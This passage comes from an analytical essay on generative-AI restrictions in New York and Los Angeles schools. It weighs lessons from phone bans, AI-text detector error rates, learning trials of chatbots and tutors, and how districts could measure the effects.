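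The best AI-text detectors have improved a great deal. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that one commercial product could keep the share of human-written texts it wrongly flagged below 0.5%. An open-source detector did far worse. But they tested texts such as news articles and reviews, so the results may not hold for a 13-year-old's homework, or for chatbots released since then.

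Even a low error rate adds up over a school year. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and a student hands in 20 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Even if a detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest essays, each honest student has about a 10% chance of being flagged at some point in the year, or about three students in a class of 30. A flag can be a reason to ask a student to explain the essay, but it should not be enough for a punishment. New York's ban on using AI for decisions about students may support this limit, though the policy does not mention detectors.

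### Objections

Some objections concern the students who gain most from the technology. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that AI tools can help teachers adapt lessons for students with special needs or limited English, and that schools shouldn't give up this benefit. New York's exceptions should protect many of these students if the people reviewing the software recognise which tools the students depend on.

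Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, criticised the New York policy as a "blanket" ban "without exceptions". That isn't accurate, since the policy still allows teachers to generate lessons with AI, which was one of his examples. His other example, teachers using AI to give students faster feedback on classwork, is stronger because the rules on grading and student-facing tools may well prevent some of that.

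Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, supports restrictions but would rather schools or communities set them than a district as large and varied as New York or Los Angeles. Other supporters think the New York rule is too weak. The coalition that campaigned for a two-year moratorium welcomed it as a step in the right direction but objected to the high school pilots, the loose limits on staff and the lack of measures for judging the tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers need more protection because they may turn to chatbots for emotional support. Reactions among experts and students in Los Angeles are also mixed, according to EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

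### Is anyone measuring the effects?

There is no evidence yet on how any of these restrictions have affected students' learning or wellbeing. The 2026 rules are only a few months old, and neither city has released figures on student compliance.

New York's Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, officials and outside experts will assess the moratorium and the pilots. It will recommend a policy in April 2027, before the school year ends, so its report can't include a full year's results. The district is also developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots.

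The pilots can't show whether the moratorium works, because they take place in high schools and the moratorium applies to younger students. They also test short, supervised use of selected products, which is very different from unlimited access to ChatGPT. High schools have to apply, so the schools that take part may have more enthusiastic teachers than other schools.

Measuring the moratorium's effects would be even harder. It started everywhere in the city at once, so researchers would have to compare New York with other districts. They would also need to know how much younger students used AI beforehand. City officials admit they have little hard data on this, and they declined to release a survey that asked schools about it. If few third graders had ever used a chatbot in class, a study that found no effect on their reading would provide almost no evidence about AI's effects.

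Los Angeles is better able to measure use on its own devices. Its software records which apps students use, to the second, and the district plans to study its screen-time data at the end of the year, according to Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026). Its AI committee is due to recommend a policy to the school board by then. The records could show whether students still reach AI tools through district laptops and accounts. The district would have to ask students, or compare their writing at home with their writing in class, to find out whether they have moved to their own computers.

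## Which lessons from phone bans carry over to AI?

Until someone measures the effects of AI restrictions, schools have to decide how far to rely on the record of phone bans. A finding about phones carries over only if its cause is also present with AI. The two differ on most of the features that shaped the phone results:

| Feature | Phones | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff lock it away? | Yes, for the school day | Only on school devices, accounts and networks |
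| Can staff see a breach? | Usually, if the phone is out | Rarely, unless students work under supervision |
| Where does the harm arise? | In lessons, at lunch and at home | Largely in homework |
| What do students turn to instead? | Laptops, smartwatches, talking | The same chatbots on their own devices |
| What teaching use is lost? | Class polls, looking things up | Tutoring, feedback, translation, reading support |

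Substitution is a bigger problem for AI bans than for phone bans. A student who can't open ChatGPT on a school laptop can get exactly the same help at home, whereas a student whose phone is banned has to settle for a different distraction, such as a game on a laptop.

### Does a block cut use as a pouch does?

Lockable pouches reduce phone use because most students have one phone and the school controls it all day. A web filter blocks only some of the ways to reach a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports on a national survey of 1,017 teenagers, 70% of whom used AI for schoolwork. Among those users, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school device or network, and 59% of that group had used a personal device instead.

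How much a block reduces total use depends on where students use AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of their AI use for schoolwork is on school devices and a block removes 80% of that:

fall in total use = 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%

Surveys rarely cover where students use AI for schoolwork. The nearest figure is from *Hand in Hand*, a Center for Democracy & Technology survey report (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). Among students who chatted with AI for personal reasons, 31% did so through a device, tool or software from their school. That figure counts students instead of hours and leaves out schoolwork, so the share of AI use for schoolwork that goes through school technology could be quite different.

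Some evidence suggests it is lower. Securly, which sells monitoring software to schools, counted about 1.2 million AI conversations by 116,950 students in 80 days (*1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days*). That is about one conversation per student every eight days, which seems low for teenagers who use AI regularly for homework. But Securly's data don't cover what the same students did elsewhere. In a district where most students take a school laptop home, the share could be much higher.

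The table varies the first figure and holds the 80% fixed. The last column assumes that 59% of the blocked use moves to personal devices. This is a rough assumption, because the survey's 59% is the share of blocked students who had switched, not the share of their use that moved.

| Share of AI use on school devices | Fall if no use moves | Fall if 59% of blocked use moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
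| 30% | 24% | 10% |
| 31% (survey of personal chats) | 25% | 10% |
| 60% | 48% | 20% |

Phone bans make switching harder at school but not at home, where students do their homework.

Supervision is a closer equivalent of a phone pouch. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, who put their phones away and worked at computers while two supervisors watched each room. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of those forbidden to.

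Supervision also seems to work on a much larger scale. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths program. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to draw or adjust a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, high school students' time on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems, and college students' time fell by 27%. In college placement tests, relative time on word problems fell by about 12% when students were unsupervised and did not fall when they were supervised.

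The finding that strict phone storage reduces phone use therefore carries over to supervised work, but only weakly to web filters. The phone trial in Indian colleges fits this too. KQED's *Inside the Latest Global Research on School Cellphone Bans* notes that those classrooms had few laptops or tablets, so collecting the phones may have removed every digital distraction.

### Will punishments rise at first?

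Suspensions rose in the first year of phone bans, probably because schools were punishing phone use itself. Punishments over AI have risen too. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that 64% of teachers in 2023–24 said students at their school had got into trouble or faced other consequences over real or suspected AI use, up 16 percentage points from the year before. Laird and colleagues found no significant further increase in the following year.

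This looks like the rise and levelling off seen with phones, but bans probably didn't cause it, because school policies were becoming more permissive over the same period. More likely, more students were using AI and more teachers were looking for it. A ban could still increase punishments by turning uses that teachers had tolerated into offences.

Punishments for AI use are also more likely to be mistaken. A teacher can see a phone in a student's hand, but usually has to infer AI use from the finished work. In Laird and colleagues' survey, 71% of teachers said AI had given them the additional burden of working out whether students' work was their own.

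Even an accurate detector catches only some kinds of AI use. Contractor and Reyes checked their students' essays with Pangram, a commercial detector. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, but the share of text flagged was only 22 percentage points higher among them than among students who weren't allowed to use it. Many of the users had asked the chatbot to explain something and then written the essay themselves. A rule against handing in AI-written text is therefore easier to enforce than a rule against using AI at all. Middlebury's rule on Wikipedia similarly barred students from citing it but not from reading it.

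Schools should also take the racial gap in Florida's phone suspensions as a warning, since AI rules leave even more to a teacher's judgement.

### Will rules vary from class to class?

Phone rules varied in practice because schools often left individual teachers to enforce them. The same thing is happening with AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 28% of teenagers said the rules varied a lot between their teachers, and 35% didn't know or didn't understand their school's rules. Only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed when they could use AI for schoolwork.

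Some schools contradict themselves on AI use. The University of Chicago describes a study of a small, mostly Midwestern sample of school policies, in which a school might encourage students to use AI for feedback in one document while blocking every major AI platform.

Eduwonk's *The Smartphone War Is Over and We Lost* (2025) argues that the best phone policies "don't turn teachers into cops" and gives this as a reason for total bans. The reasoning is sound for phones, because teachers have nothing to police when students have no phones in class. It doesn't hold for AI and homework, where a total ban gives teachers more to police because they also have to look for uses that leave no trace in the work.

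### Would an AI ban change test scores more?

American phone bans barely changed test scores, but this result is a poor guide to the effects of an AI ban. A phone ban removes a distraction, while an AI ban is mainly meant to make students practise. Experiments on AI and learning are better evidence of what students could gain or lose from such a ban.

The best known is a trial in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which was published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also worked on the phone trial in India. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 high school students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023.

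Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutoring version of the same model, which used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as their textbook, Knowledge at Wharton explains. The researchers then tested everyone without AI. Compared with students who never had it, the results were:

| Help during practice | Practice problems | Later test without AI |
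|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who used the tutoring version of the chatbot did no better on the test than those who had practised on their own. Common Sense Media writes that the tutoring version led to "more retention", which is true only in comparison with the ordinary chatbot.

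Blocking the ordinary chatbot would have helped these students, while blocking the tutor would have lowered their practice scores and made little difference to what they learned. A school that judged the blocks by practice scores would have concluded that both did harm.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite for an ordinary chatbot. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though that result narrowly misses statistical significance. They also wrote better essays without help.

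Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group more often admitted breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding those who did reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the later results are more trustworthy.

The two trials probably had different results because students used the chatbot differently. In Turkey, many students used it as a crutch while practising maths. At Middlebury, 61% of AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% had it do the work for them. Those 9% wrote better essays while they had AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison isn't randomised, but it fits the Turkish result. The Middlebury students were also strong undergraduates paid partly by results.

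Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD from AI across 14 other experiments. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about the chatbots that most students use. Microsoft, which sells AI, warns in its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking.

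The Middlebury trial also gave every student the same time to work. At home, a student can paste the question into an AI tool, copy the answer and stop working. The drop in time spent on word problems suggests that many do this, and Rismanchian and colleagues found signs that they learn less as a result. On supervised placement tests, students' odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval, 2% to 44%).

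FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* overstates this as a fall from about 80% of answers correct to about 60%. If students started at 80%, a 25% fall in the odds would take them to 75%. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used AI, and most of them work for McGraw Hill, which makes ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of another cause for a drop that affects only problems students can paste into a chatbot and disappears under supervision.

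No clear harm from chatbots has appeared in average test scores. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) compares American states and cities by how much ChatGPT activity dropped in the summer holidays, a sign of how much students there used it for school. High school scores were no worse where students used it more. The study is useful because it covers students' actual use of chatbots, but averages for states and cities could hide losses among some students and gains among others.

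These results suggest that an AI ban could raise or lower scores, depending on which uses it stops. It would probably do most good by stopping students from copying answers and most harm by taking away a tutor they use well.

Age matters too. New York's moratorium stops at eighth grade, but Rismanchian and colleagues found no clear change in fifth graders' study time and a fall of only 9% in middle school. Younger students may therefore have had less to gain from a ban. That may be changing quickly, since RAND surveys reported by Education Week (2026) found that the share of middle school students using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025, just as the ALEKS study's data on study time were ending.

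### When are calculators the better comparison?

AI is more like a calculator than a phone when it can complete an exercise that a teacher set for practice. With either tool, only a test without it shows what students have learned. How students use the tool also affects what they learn, as the two chatbots in Turkey show.

But comparing AI to calculators makes AI look safer than it is. Using calculators in lessons did not harm the average student's arithmetic, while the Turkish students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did clearly worse without it. A student with a calculator still has to work out which calculation a question needs, whereas a chatbot can answer the whole question from a photo of the page.

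Phones are the better comparison when the worry is distraction or students' relationships. Laird and colleagues found that 42% of students said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion. Chatting with a companion bot during a lesson is much the same as scrolling through social media. A school ban can stop this in class but, as with phones, it can't do much about what students do in the evening.

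### The case for using phone bans as a guide

Friedler and Turner Lee think schools acted too late on phones. They would ban AI for essays, homework help and coding until its effects are better known, except in classes about AI. Some Silicon Valley schools for wealthy families restricted phones long before the recent bans, and Friedler and Turner Lee argue that it would be fair to give less wealthy students the same protection from AI.

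Michael Bloomberg, whose administration enforced New York's first phone ban, writes that AI could set students back "even farther than mobile phones have" (Bloomberg, 2025). He cites positive results from that ban, but they are weak support because most schools barely enforced it.

The comparison is stronger as an argument about shared rules. A student who writes an essay without AI may lose out to classmates who use it, just as one who puts a phone away may miss out while friends keep scrolling. In the Middlebury trial, graders rated the essays of students with access to AI 0.34 SD higher. A rule that most students follow would reduce that disadvantage, and phone bans show that a rule can change behaviour considerably even when many students sometimes break it.

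A large district can also influence AI products themselves, which was never the aim of phone bans. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent leader, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the most harmful features. If they did, students could benefit at home too.

### The case against

Education Futures' *The tool was never the problem* cites the American pouch study, in which phone use fell but academic results hardly changed, to argue against control as a response to AI. Illingworth also sees earlier prohibitions in education as evidence against AI bans. But the pouch result is weak evidence about an AI ban meant to make students do their own exercises.

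A better objection is that a phone ban works while students are in school, but much of the harm from AI probably comes from homework. A block on school devices can remove supervised uses, which are the easiest to make safe, and leave students with an ordinary chatbot at home. Even Rismanchian, whose data give some of the best reasons to worry, doesn't think simply banning AI is the answer, according to FutureEd. He wants students to value learning enough to resist the temptation.

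A 14-year-old with three assignments due the next day may struggle to limit their own AI use. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that 67% of students in a RAND survey said using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking, yet the share using it for homework kept growing. Schools probably need some supervised work to support students' good intentions.

Students also have more to lose from AI bans than from phone bans, particularly those with special needs, a group that Janice Jackson, the former Chicago schools chief, mentioned to Walker. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of students with a special-education or disability plan had adapted an AI tool to their learning needs, compared with 34% of other students. Exemptions can protect students with such plans, but a student without one may lose a useful tool.

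The objections are convincing against a filter used on its own, but weaker against a rule that moves important work into supervised lessons and keeps tested tutors available. Such a rule addresses the homework problem and sacrifices fewer benefits.

### How could a district measure the effects?

ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, which makes its effects hard to measure. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* lists this as a main obstacle, together with schools' uneven recovery from the pandemic. A district can avoid both problems by introducing a restriction in stages and choosing at random which schools start first:

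| School year | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| Second | Restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| Third | Restriction | Restriction | No restriction |
| Fourth | Restriction | Restriction | Restriction |

In the second and third years, researchers can compare restricted schools with those still waiting. Because the order is random, principals who are keen on the rule can't all go first, as may have happened with the early pouch schools. Comparing schools within the same year also matters because chatbots change quickly. By the fourth year no comparison schools remain, so the main results have to come from earlier years. New York and Los Angeles already have restrictions, but could run the design in reverse by lifting them in randomly chosen schools first.

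Districts should use the first year to find out how much students use AI, and where. Brookings' *3 reasons why going slow to go fast is the right approach* describes a district that audited screen time and reviewed its teaching before introducing new tools. Surveys alone won't be enough. At Middlebury, 17% of students with access to AI said they had used it to draft text, but their chat records showed that 29% had. A district could also use the ALEKS method, which compares the time students spend on homework problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with the time they spend on problems that are hard to paste. This method will work less well as AI agents learn to operate web pages by themselves.

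Researchers should mainly measure what students can do without AI, in a supervised test and a piece of writing, and measure it again some weeks later. They should also track punishments by race and disability, and whether students with exemptions keep their tools. They should record teachers' use of AI as well, since a ban on students may not affect it. After a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, which Barshay reports on, Sungu said that some teachers seemed to replace their own work with AI, with poor results.

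A weak restriction would need an enormous study. Suppose that ending all AI use would raise students' scores without AI by 0.2 SD, an invented figure, and that smaller cuts in use have proportionally smaller effects. If half the schools have the restriction, a rough formula for the number needed is:

schools needed = 4 × 0.04 × (2.8 ÷ effect in SD)²

The 0.04 is the variance between school averages that remains after adjusting for earlier scores, assuming that a fifth of the variance in scores lies between schools and that earlier scores explain four fifths of that share. The 2.8 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

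| Restriction | Fall in AI use | Effect on scores | Schools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, with 59% of blocked use moving elsewhere | 10% | 0.02 SD | About 3,100 |
| Block, with no use moving elsewhere | 24% | 0.05 SD | About 500 |
| All AI use ends | 100% | 0.2 SD | About 30 |

Following the same schools over several years could reduce these numbers somewhat. But New York has only about 1,600 schools, so a study there of a block that students can get around could easily find no effect, and officials might wrongly conclude that AI makes no difference to learning. A district would learn more by testing a stronger change, such as having students do all graded writing in supervised lessons.

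Schools can test the tools they still allow much faster than they can study the restriction itself. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes small, practitioner-led randomised trials of an AI tutor for GCSE science. Trials like these can help a district decide which tools to exempt while the study of the restriction is still running.
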